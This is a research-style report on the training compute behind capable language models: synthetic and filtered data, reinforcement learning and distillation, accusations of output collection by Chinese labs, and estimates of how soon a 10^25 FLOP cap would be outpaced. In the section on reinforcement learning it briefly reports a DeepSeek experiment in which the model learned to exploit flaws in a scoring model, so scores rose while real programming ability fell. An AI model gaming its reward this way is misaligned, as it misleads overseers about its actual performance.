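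Moonshot compared repeating text with rewriting it by training an early version of Kimi K2 on encyclopedia text and testing it on SimpleQA's obscure questions. Ten passes over the original text gave a score of 23.8%. Ten passes over a single rewritten version gave 27.4%, and one pass over each of ten rewritten versions gave 28.9%. For K2's actual training, Moonshot rewrote each body of text at most twice. It also turned mathematical documents into study notes and translated some from other languages. *Kimi K2* lists invented facts as an unsolved risk of using such data on a larger scale.

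The benefit of rewritten text depends on its form. Niklaus and colleagues mixed equal parts rewritten text and filtered web pages. Of eight earlier rewriting methods, only one, which produces questions and answers, clearly beat DCLM (14.6 to 13.8). Rewriting pages as math word problems with worked solutions scored higher, at 15.3. A rewriter with 1 billion parameters worked at least as well as one with 27 billion (15.3 to 14.8), so the benefit doesn't require knowledge from a stronger model.

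Using a small model to rewrite text also keeps the compute low. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes how a data supplier generated over 8 trillion tokens for Trinity Large, a model from the American company Arcee. Generating that much text with a billion-parameter model would take 1.6×10^22 FLOP, plus about as much again to read the originals. A model with 30 billion active parameters would need about 10^24 FLOP in total, a tenth of the 10^25 threshold. Researchers don't always count the compute used for rewriting. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), for example, leaves it out of its training totals. The EU counts it unless the resulting data is public.

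Results for entirely synthetic data conflict. *It's All Training* (2026) compared models with 600 million parameters that differed only in their pretraining data. The model trained on SYNTH, a fully synthetic collection, scored 11 to 17 points higher than two trained on Wikipedia and on educational PDFs, even though only those two had extra training in answering questions. But in tests by Niklaus and colleagues, SYNTH scored 10.0, well below DCLM. SYNTH already contains instructions and answers in test-like formats, so its ranking may depend heavily on how researchers ask the questions and which web text they compare it with.

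A capable model trained with under 10^25 FLOP does not need synthetic data. Microsoft used no data written by language models to pretrain MAI-Thinking-1, and tried to remove any such data from the web pages it collected.

### A final phase on the best data

Developers usually save some of their best data for the end of pretraining, when the optimizer takes smaller steps and later text is less likely to overwrite what the model has learned. Qwen3 trained on about 30 trillion tokens of general text, then 5 trillion with more science, code and reasoning, then hundreds of billions of tokens from long documents. Microsoft raised mathematics and science from 21% to 35% of the mix for the final 3.55 trillion tokens and kept code at 55%. DeepSeek added records of models using software tools over many steps.

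Leaving reasoning examples until the end of training may be a mistake. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of good web text. He gave them facts such as "Ann was born in 1987" and "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and asked for Bob's year of birth without letting them write out steps. With three years to choose from, most models did no better than guessing, and the best got about half right. Allen-Zhu recommends including reasoning examples from early in pretraining, because later training tends to improve skills that a model already has. The experiment shows that the models lacked the skill, but it doesn't show that adding the examples earlier would have produced it.

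### How much compute better data saves

The most direct comparison of data with model design is *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an article on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website. It combined model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, using up to 10^19 FLOP per run. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data reduced the compute needed to reach the same score on ten fairly easy tests by a factor of 12, while switching from the 2019 model design to the 2025 design reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

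For other experiments, the saving has to be estimated from test scores:

| Change | Compute per run | Approximate saving |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 web text to 2025 web text | 10^19 FLOP | 12 times |
| DCLM to a half-rewritten mix with mathematical problems | 1.5×10^20 FLOP | 1.5 times |
| DCLM to Nemotron-CC | 4.8×10^22 FLOP | 2 times |
| FineWeb-Edu to Nemotron-CC | 4.8×10^22 FLOP | 4.5 times |

The estimate for the half-rewritten mix comes from Niklaus and colleagues' results for models of different sizes. A model with about 780 million parameters trained on that mix should match one with 1.2 billion trained on DCLM. The last two rows use tests in which Nvidia trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. Allen-Zhu reports that the model trained on Nemotron-CC, which combines filtering with rewriting, scored 3 points higher than the one trained on DCLM and 7 points higher than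 the one trained on FineWeb-Edu. In his own runs, going from 3 to 8 billion parameters added 4.6 points on a similar set of tests, and the table uses that rate to convert points to compute.

Allen-Zhu also matched Llama 3.1-8B with a fifteenth of its tokens, but his model had a better architecture as well as different data. He estimates that the architecture saved about 30% of the tokens, which would attribute a roughly tenfold reduction to data and tuning. Even that factor probably overstates the gain in compute efficiency, because Meta trained Llama 3.1-8B so far past the Chinchilla ratio that the last few trillion tokens added little.

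These figures may not hold for a model near 10^25 FLOP, which uses about 200 times as much compute as the largest runs in the table. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* suggests that a small model benefits more from careful selection because it has little capacity for anything else. A large model can absorb mediocre text, and strict filtering would force it to train on the same material many times. Still, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that better data explains most of the progress usually credited to algorithms. If so, two developers using the same architecture and amount of training compute could produce models of very different ability.

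### Rare facts

Good data seems to help least with obscure facts, because a model also needs enough parameters to store them. V4-Flash trained on almost as much text as V4-Pro but knows far fewer obscure facts, which DeepSeek attributes to V4-Flash's smaller size. Before post-training, Qwen3-235B beat the much larger DeepSeek-V3 on 14 of 15 tests, all except INCLUDE, which tests regional knowledge in many languages. Even with rewritten training text, Kimi K2 scored only 31.0% on SimpleQA, compared with 42.3% for the best rival listed in *Kimi K2 Base*, its download page.

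Looking facts up can make up for some of this. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) tested models that could search their own pretraining data while answering MMLU questions. On average, searching improved results by the same amount as training with 4.9 times the compute, but for the largest model the equivalent was only 2.9 times. Much of the knowledge in the data was evidently missing from the models' parameters.

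### Whether text runs out below 10^25 FLOP

At Microsoft's ratio of 500 to 1,000 tokens per active parameter, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would use 29 to 41 trillion tokens. Microsoft had 29.2 trillion unique tokens after filtering and deduplication, so a developer with a similar collection would need to repeat little of it. At 10^26 FLOP, the same ratio would require 91 to 129 trillion tokens, at least three times what Microsoft had. A shortage of text is thus a bigger problem for developers using well over 10^25 FLOP than for those using less.

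The best text runs short much sooner. Microsoft had only 0.3 trillion tokens of mathematics and trained on them more than five times on average, while leaving most of its foreign-language text unused. It allowed at most eight passes over any data set. The model with 20 billion active parameters in the first table would need 83 trillion tokens, or nearly three passes over Microsoft's whole collection, including the parts Microsoft left out. A developer who wants a model that small would need a lot of rewritten text or would have to stop training well below 10^25 FLOP.

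## Post-training, longer reasoning and learning from stronger models

When DeepSeek-V3 came out, it was well behind OpenAI's reasoning model o1. A month later DeepSeek released R1, which was built on the same pretrained model and matched o1 in mathematics. The additional training took 147,000 chip hours, 5.5% as many as pretraining V3. Post-training therefore accounts for much of what the best low-compute models can do. Some of their ability may also come from larger models, because a developer can train on a larger model's answers without adding that model's training compute to its own total.

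### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, a paper in Nature, describe how DeepSeek did this. It first trained a model called R1-Zero, starting from V3 as it was after pretraining. R1-Zero had no worked solutions to imitate. It practised on problems whose answers a program can check, by comparing a number with the known answer or by running code against tests. The method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, repeats four steps:

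1. The model writes 16 answers to the same problem.
2. The checking program gives each answer a reward r, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. (A second reward, for using the required format, is left out here.)
3. The training program compares each answer with the rest of its group. The answer's advantage is A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.
4. The training program makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those of answers with a negative advantage less likely. It limits the size of each change and penalizes the model for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself.

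If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If 15 are correct, each of them gets only +0.26 and the wrong one gets −3.87. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, all the answers score the same, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

The method therefore needs a pretrained model that can already solve a problem occasionally. At the start, R1-Zero solved 15.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition. If the model has that chance of solving a problem, 93% of groups will contain at least one correct answer. If the chance is one in a thousand, only 1.6% will.

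An older method, PPO, trains a second model of about the same size to predict the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the Nature paper, describes a test on a small model in which PPO nearly matched the group method after careful tuning. The main benefit of comparing answers within a group is saving the memory and compute that the second model needs.

By the end of training, R1-Zero solved 77.9% of the AIME problems, or 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers. Its answers had grown to thousands of tokens, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" had become five to seven times as frequent. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the pretrained V3 and fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples before reinforcement learning. It then started again from the pretrained V3, fine-tuned it on about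 800,000 examples, most of them correct answers from the previous stage, and finished with more reinforcement learning. R1 scored only two points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, but on the open-ended requests of Arena-Hard it scored 92.3%, compared with R1-Zero's 53.6%.

These are some of DeepSeek's results, in per cent:

| Test | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
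| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 43.2 | 78.8 | – |
| LiveCodeBench (short programs) | 36.2 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider (editing programs in several languages) | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

The gains are largest where a program can check answers quickly. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each check took too long. On questions about obscure facts, R1 improved by only five points and remained far behind o1.

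Leaked questions could explain part of the AIME gain, because the competition took place before DeepSeek finished collecting V3's training text. DeepSeek removed about six million texts that overlapped with mathematics tests, but says its filter could miss paraphrases. But the score rose almost as much on the 2024 Chinese olympiad, which took place after the text collection ended in July 2024.

Reinforcement learning works less well when another model scores the answers. In one DeepSeek experiment, the scores kept rising while performance on programming problems fell, because the model being trained had learned to exploit flaws in the scoring model. DeepSeek therefore used scoring models only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage.

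### The cost of R1 in dollars and in FLOP

DeepSeek puts the cost of the 147,000 chip hours at $294,000, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. R1-Zero took 101,000 hours, R1 took 41,000, and making the fine-tuning examples took 5,000. Like the $5.6 million figure for V3, this one is credible but covers only part of the cost. It leaves out the pretraining of V3, which R1 was built on, and trial runs on a smaller model.

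R1-Zero's share of the FLOP was probably much smaller than its share of the chip hours. It trained for 10,400 steps on 512 answers each, or 5.3 million answers. The correct answers that DeepSeek later collected for fine-tuning averaged about 6,100 tokens in mathematics and 7,400 in programming. If R1-Zero's answers averaged 7,000 tokens, and each token took 2 FLOP per active parameter to generate and 6 to train on, the total is:

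5.3×10^6 × 7,000 × 8 × 37×10^9 ≈ 1.1×10^22 FLOP

At the speed DeepSeek reached in pretraining, the same chips would have performed 1.2×10^23 FLOP in 101,000 hours, about eleven times the estimate. The estimate leaves out the computation for attention and for the comparison with the earlier copy of the model, so the real ratio may be closer to five.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining fell 3% short of 10^25 FLOP, so post-training could push the total over the threshold. If post-training cost a tenth as much as pretraining and performed operations at a tenth of the speed, it would add 1% to the FLOP and leave the total under the threshold. However, DeepSeek has improved its software for generating answers since R1, so post-training probably added more than that.

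### Training specialists and merging them

R1 went through one sequence of stages. For V4, according to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company trained more than ten specialist models in areas such as mathematics and programming, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the group method. It then merged them into one model through on-policy distillation.

In ordinary distillation, the student model learns from text that the teacher has written. It never practises recovering from its own mistakes, because the teacher doesn't make the same ones. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer itself. At every token, the training program compares the student's probabilities for the next token with those of the relevant specialist, and measures the difference as

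D = Σ p ln(p / q)

where p is the student's probability for a token, q is the teacher's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Suppose only two tokens are plausible. The student gives them 0.6 and 0.4, and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then D is 0.31. If training moves the student to 0.8 and 0.2, D falls to 0.04. The total loss is a weighted sum of these differences over all the specialists.

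This gives the student far more information than reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a checked answer of 7,000 tokens provides one reward, while the specialist provides a full set of probabilities at each of the 7,000 positions. DeepSeek replaced a stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks with this method, and reports that it avoids most of the performance loss that often comes from mixing tasks or averaging the specialists' parameters.

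On-policy distillation in this form requires access to the teacher's internal calculations. DeepSeek could use it with its own specialists, but not with a closed American model, which it could reach only through an online service that returns text.

### Longer reasoning in place of a larger model

DeepSeek also trained V4 to work with different amounts of reasoning, by changing the length limits and the penalty for long answers during reinforcement learning. On knowledge and reasoning tests, it allowed 8,000 tokens of context with no reasoning, 128,000 in the "High" mode and 384,000 in the "Max" mode. These are limits, and most answers are probably much shorter. The scores are in per cent:

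| Test | Flash, none | Flash, High | Flash, Max | Pro, none | Pro, High | Pro, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT February 2026 (competition mathematics) | 40.8 | 91.9 | 94.8 | 31.7 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
| Apex (very hard mathematics) | 1.0 | 19.1 | 33.0 | 0.4 | 27.4 | 38.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.2 | 87.4 | 88.1 | 72.9 | 89.1 | 90.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (short programs) | 55.2 | 88.4 | 91.6 | 56.8 | 89.8 | 93.5 |
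| SimpleQA Verified (obscure facts) | 23.1 | 28.9 | 34.1 | 45.0 | 46.2 | 57.9 |
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (tasks on a command line) | 49.1 | 56.6 | 56.9 | 59.1 | 63.3 | 67.9 |
| BrowseComp (hard web searches) | – | 53.5 | 73.2 | – | 80.4 | 83.4 |

The last two are agent tests. For BrowseComp, DeepSeek allowed up to 500 steps and 512,000 tokens.

V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and V4-Pro has 49 billion, so V4-Flash can write almost four times as many tokens with the same compute. Leaving out attention, an answer that fills the limit takes

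2 × 13×10^9 × 384,000 ≈ 1.0×10^16 FLOP

for V4-Flash in Max mode and 1.25×10^16 for V4-Pro in High mode. At these similar limits, V4-Flash does slightly better on competition mathematics and short programs, and clearly better on Apex. But it scores 12 points lower on obscure facts and 6 to 7 points lower on the agent tests. V4-Pro knows more obscure facts with no reasoning at all than V4-Flash does with the largest budget.

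V4-Flash was pretrained with only 2.5×10^24 FLOP, but DeepSeek judges its reasoning in Max mode to be comparable to that of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, the closed models of late 2025. Judging by DeepSeek's scores for their successors, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, this is plausible for most tests but not the hardest. V4-Flash scored 94.8% on HMMT, close to GPT-5.4's 97.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 94.7%, but on Apex it scored 33.0%, compared with 54.1% for GPT-5.4 and 60.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

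A model is pretrained once, but every long answer it writes uses additional compute. V4-Pro's pretraining took 7.2×10^24 FLOP more than V4-Flash's, which is enough for V4-Flash to write about 720 million answers of 384,000 tokens each. A limit on training compute doesn't cover the compute used to write answers, so a user with a few thousand hard problems can use long answers to get much of the benefit of a larger model without anyone training one.

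### Llama 4 Behemoth as a teacher

Training on a stronger model's answers takes very little compute. DeepSeek made smaller reasoning models by fine-tuning versions of Qwen and Llama on 800,000 examples from R1, totaling 4.3 billion tokens. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on them for three passes takes about 2.5×10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute used to pretrain V3. DeepSeek reports that these models reason better than the original post-trained versions.

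Meta used a teacher during pretraining as well. When it released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it said that Maverick had learned partly from Llama 4 Behemoth, a model with 288 billion active parameters that was still in training. Meta's training mixture had more than 30 trillion tokens. If Behemoth was to train on 30 trillion, its pretraining would take

6 × 288×10^9 × 30×10^12 ≈ 5.2×10^25 FLOP

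This is 23 times Maverick's 2.2×10^24 FLOP and well over the 10^25 threshold. Even running the finished teacher once over Maverick's 22 trillion tokens would take 1.3×10^25 FLOP, nearly six times Maverick's training compute. Meta avoided most of this extra compute by reusing calculations from Behemoth's training.

Maverick is therefore a clear case of a model trained with under 10^25 FLOP that depended on a much larger one. However, a large teacher does not ensure a good student, since Maverick fell short of the older V3.

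### The evidence about American models' outputs

As far as outsiders know, Chinese developers have no teacher model comparable to Behemoth, but American companies say these developers have used American models instead. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese companies: over 150,000 to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic said the companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The requests concentrated on reasoning, programming and tool use, and some had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning. Anthropic based its attributions on internet addresses and account data, and says that other companies saw the same activity in some cases.

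OpenAI made a similar accusation that month. According to Just Security, the company told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers.

In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of collecting model outputs on a large scale. CyberScoop quotes the advisory as calling this "the core—not merely a supplement" of their strategy. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory dates the activity from late 2024 and lists the models each company targeted.

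AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report from November, is based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. Some Chinese researchers have openly described using US models this way. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University wrote in 2024 that they had selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models.

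TechRadar reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington denied the accusation. According to AsiaOne, Chinese officials at talks in July 2026 defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against any theft of intellectual property. Anthropic also calls distillation legitimate in general, and American companies routinely use it on their own models. However, OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to train competitors. Hsiao (2026) points out in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that American developers also build products on Chinese open models, which the Chinese developers have released for others to use.

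DeepSeek states in *DeepSeek-R1* that V3's pretraining data consisted only of ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. It acknowledges that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. It says it did not deliberately include such text in the final phase of pretraining. This account doesn't cover V3's post-training or DeepSeek's later models.

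### How much capability came this way

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic says the Chinese models' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but gives no measurement. All of these sources have an interest in the answer. Anthropic, for example, supports restrictions on chip exports to China, and argues in the same statement that distillation makes those restrictions more necessary.

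There were enough exchanges to matter in post-training. Moonshot had 3.4 million, four times the number of examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, though a single agent task may involve many exchanges. That is far too few to replace pretraining, since even at 10,000 tokens each they would contain 34 billion tokens, about 0.2% of what Kimi K2 trained on. But the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a developer benefited. MiniMax accounted for about four fifths of the exchanges Anthropic counted and DeepSeek for less than 1%, yet DeepSeek has the stronger record in low-compute models. DeepSeek may have relied more on OpenAI's models.

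Distillation is a weak explanation for V3's efficiency in pretraining. DeepSeek's text collection ended in July 2024, before the campaign that the American agencies describe. V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B in mathematics and programming before any post-training. The savings from using fewer parameters per token also don't depend on where the text came from. Stray OpenAI answers on web pages may have helped, but other developers collected web pages too.

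R1-Zero is also hard to explain as a copy of o1. OpenAI released its first o1 model in September 2024, after V3's text collection had ended, and R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used only checked answers. If DeepSeek's description is accurate, R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME without a stronger teacher. The evidence is less clear for the final versions of V3 and R1, because their fine-tuning could have included outside material that DeepSeek did not describe.

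The case that learning from stronger models contributed a lot is strongest for the agent models of late 2025 and 2026. Tool use and agentic programming were among the main targets of the requests Anthropic detected. R1 could not use tools and was only modestly better than V3 at fixing software bugs. Good examples of long agent tasks are expensive to produce, and a single worked task from a stronger model can save a student model many failed attempts. But developers can also train these skills with automatic checks, so progress in them doesn't prove copying.

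Measuring distillation's effect directly would require training the same pretrained model twice, once with the American models' answers and once without, and comparing the results on private tests. The Chinese developers could run this experiment, but outsiders don't have the data. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, expects models built by distillation to lose ground as American companies get better at detecting it. A slower test would be to see whether Chinese models fall further behind as access tightens. A growing lag would suggest that distillation matters more, and an unchanged lag that it matters less, although tighter chip restrictions could also increase the lag.

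Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 shows that a developer does not need a stronger model's text for pretraining. But when a model trained with under 10^25 FLOP did learn from one trained with more than 10^25, its own FLOP count understates the compute behind its abilities. If a cap had also prevented anyone from training the teacher, another developer might not be able to repeat the result.

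## Estimating what a cap at 10^25 FLOP would allow

A cap at 10^25 FLOP would probably stop developers from training a model as capable as today's best for one to three years. After that, if training methods keep improving at their recent pace, developers could train one within the cap. The delay depends mainly on how much compute it takes to train today's best models and how quickly that amount is shrinking.

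### The time-to-fit formula

Suppose that reaching some level of capability takes C FLOP today, and that better methods divide this figure by g each year. After t years it takes C / g^t. The capability fits under a cap of L FLOP once C / g^t has fallen to L, which happens after

t = ln(C / L) / ln(g)

For example, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 3.3×10^25 after one year at g = 3, and 1.1×10^25 after two. It fits under 10^25 after 2.30 / 1.10 ≈ 2.1 years. The table gives the wait in years for this and two larger starting figures:

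| Compute needed today | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 3×10^26 FLOP | 4.9 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 1.5×10^27 FLOP | 7.2 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 2.3 |

The first row is the upper limit that Anthropic has disclosed for most of its 2026 models. The other two are guesses that Nesov posted in backslashN's thread. He suggests 3×10^26 for Claude Fable 5 and 1.5×10^27 for Anthropic's next large model, whose pretraining he expects to begin in January 2027.

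Because the formula uses logarithms, the date is fairly insensitive to errors in C. After Anthropic's disclosure, Nesov cut his estimate for the Claude Opus 4 series to a quarter of its earlier value. A fourfold error like that moves the date by 15 months at g = 3 and 9 months at g = 6.

### Testing the formula on past models

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1×10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 did better on most standard tests 21 months later with 3.4×10^24. That implies

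g ≥ (2.1×10^25 / 3.4×10^24)^(1/1.75) ≈ 2.8

This is a minimum because V3 was better than GPT-4, and matching GPT-4 would have taken less compute. At g = 3, matching GPT-4 would have taken 3.1×10^24 FLOP by December 2024, about 10% less than V3 used.

V3 is well known for its efficiency, so a typical model of its time would give a lower rate. But under a cap, the best available methods matter more than typical ones, because developers who want to get the most out of limited compute will adopt them.

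A second test gives a faster result. CAISI found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro performed like GPT-5, which was eight months older and which Epoch AI speculatively estimates was trained with 6.7×10^25 FLOP. From that estimate, the formula predicts that reaching similar performance with 10^25 FLOP would take 21 months at g = 3 or 13 months at g = 6. V4-Pro did so after eight months, with just under 10^25 FLOP of pretraining. Epoch AI's estimate may be too high, or OpenAI may have used more compute than the best methods of the time required. In the second case, C would also be too high, because the formula assumes that C is the least compute needed, while the only figure available is usually how much one company used.

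### How fast efficiency improves

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured progress by how much less compute it took to reach an old result. By 2019, training a model to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less compute than it had originally, an average reduction by a factor of 1.7 a year.

For language models, the usual figure of three comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. Ho later worked with a different team on a higher estimate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that

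capability = k × ln(F) + b

where F is a model's training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they used three families of Llama models. Within each family, Meta had used the same methods with different amounts of compute. The average was k = 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of

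g = exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The uncertainty is very large because k appears inside an exponential. The first Llama family gives k = 0.18 and g = 5, the second gives k = 0.20 and g = 4, and the third, Llama 3.1, gives k = 0.12 and g = 20. Across the three, the plausible range for g is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to drop it. Without that result, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fit under the cap in 1.4 to 1.7 years.

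The study also followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, which gave g = 9. Comparing GPT-4 with V3 gives about the same figure after adjusting for V3's higher ability. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on the study's original scale, and V3's 133 points on Epoch AI's index convert to about 1.94. By the equation, that difference corresponds to about seven times the compute. V3's methods could therefore have matched GPT-4 with about 4.6×10^23 FLOP, which makes g about 9.

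Other researchers think these estimates are too high for anyone working with a fixed amount of compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study found between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period, which together explained less than a factor of ten. Innovations they did not test added less than another factor of ten. They attribute most of the remainder to two changes that help more at larger scale: the move to the transformer design that current language models use, and a better balance between parameters and data. In their tests, the transformer's advantage over the older design was 8-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. They also report an argument by Whitfill (2025) that the 22,000-fold figure is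 about ten times too high, because better methods and bigger budgets arrived together.

If some gains appear only as budgets grow, freezing the budget would lower g. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP one year and a better one with 3×10^25 the next. Matching the second model with the old methods would have taken 10^26, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain. But the new methods used with only 10^25 FLOP might produce a model that the old ones could match with 2.5×10^25, a 2.5-fold gain. The 2.5-fold gain is the one that applies under a cap, and with it the wait for a 10^26 capability would be 2.5 years instead of 1.9.

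This criticism matters less for a cap of 10^25 FLOP than for much lower caps. The largest models that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, and V3 had over a thousand times as many active for each token. A developer limited to 10^25 FLOP could still use a method that starts to help at 10^23 FLOP, and would miss only the gains that appear above the cap.

Patel and Han also worked at small scale in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). If their 12-fold gain from data and 3.7-fold gain from model design multiply, the total gain over six years is 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. The last column below applies each rate to a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

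| Source | What it measures | g | Years to fit under 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | gains they could explain at small scale, 2012–2023 | 1.5 at most | 5.5 or more |
| Hernandez and Brown | image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | 4.3 |
| Patel and Han | small language models, 2019–2025 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Whitfill's correction | language models, 2012–2023 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 | one pair of models, 2023–2024 | 2.8 or more | 2.2 or less |
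| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | language models, 2012–2023 | 3 | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | the most capable models | 6 (1 to 50) | 1.3 |
| Ho and colleagues | the models with the best methods | 9 (3 to 40) | 1.0 |

The low rates come from image models or tiny language models, so they are weak evidence about training near 10^25 FLOP. The most reasonable range of g for planning is 3 to 6, though nobody has measured g directly at this scale.

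### Changes over time and between abilities

The formula treats g as constant, but progress may have sped up in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed the losses OpenAI published for 13 of its models, measured on the same sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Anthropic's losses show a similar pattern. According to 机器之心, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet in 2024 and early 2025 all had a loss of 0.279. The loss then fell from 0.250 to 0.237 across the models released in 2026, and an unreleased model has reached 0.225.

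The faster fall in loss doesn't mean that g rose sevenfold, because the companies may also have used more compute, or data closer to the test material. Scores on Epoch AI's index also haven't accelerated as much. But the trend gives no reason to expect g to fall below its earlier rate soon.

The rate also differs between abilities. DeepSeek-R1 showed that reinforcement learning can greatly improve mathematical ability with a small fraction of the compute used in pretraining, while recall of obscure facts still depends heavily on a model's size. Progress in hacking at low compute seems to fall in between. Open-weight models are about three months further behind in hacking than overall. If models under the cap follow the same pattern, dangerous hacking skills would arrive a few months later than the formula suggests.

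### Research under a cap

Past rates of progress come from years when developers could run experiments of any size. If a cap prevented the experiments that lead to better methods, g would fall and the cap would last longer.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much compute such experiments have taken. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, listed 36 innovations used in pretraining Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors, and added up the compute used to train every model in each innovation's original paper. The experiments that introduced the transformer took 4×10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Those for FlashAttention, a faster way to calculate attention, took 6×10^20 FLOP. Nine of the 36 took almost no training compute, because they do the same calculation more efficiently and can be checked without a full training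 run. Some of these nine, such as ZeRO, a method for dividing a model among many chips, still needed a lot of hardware.

Barnett then calculated how many of the 36 innovations would have been possible under a limit on research compute. One limit allowed each project as much compute as it took to train GPT-2, a model from 2019, and another allowed eight H100s. Each would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that governments would have to combine them with other measures, such as legal ones.

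A cap of 10^25 FLOP on single training runs is thousands of times looser than these limits and would probably have prevented few of the 36, if any. Microsoft AI's two large tests of its data mix used 2.8×10^24 FLOP each, so this cap would also have allowed them, but MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP would not.

However, among innovations that needed a significant amount of training compute, the total per innovation rose by a factor of 2.5 a year. If this continues, the median total will reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028 and 10^25 in about the middle of 2030. Even then, a cap on single runs would not necessarily stop the work, because the total covers many runs.

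Barnett's count leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale, post-training methods and anything that closed developers kept secret, so the true amounts are higher. But researchers with less compute would use it more carefully and look for different things. A cap would make methods that save training compute more valuable, and might draw more effort into finding them.

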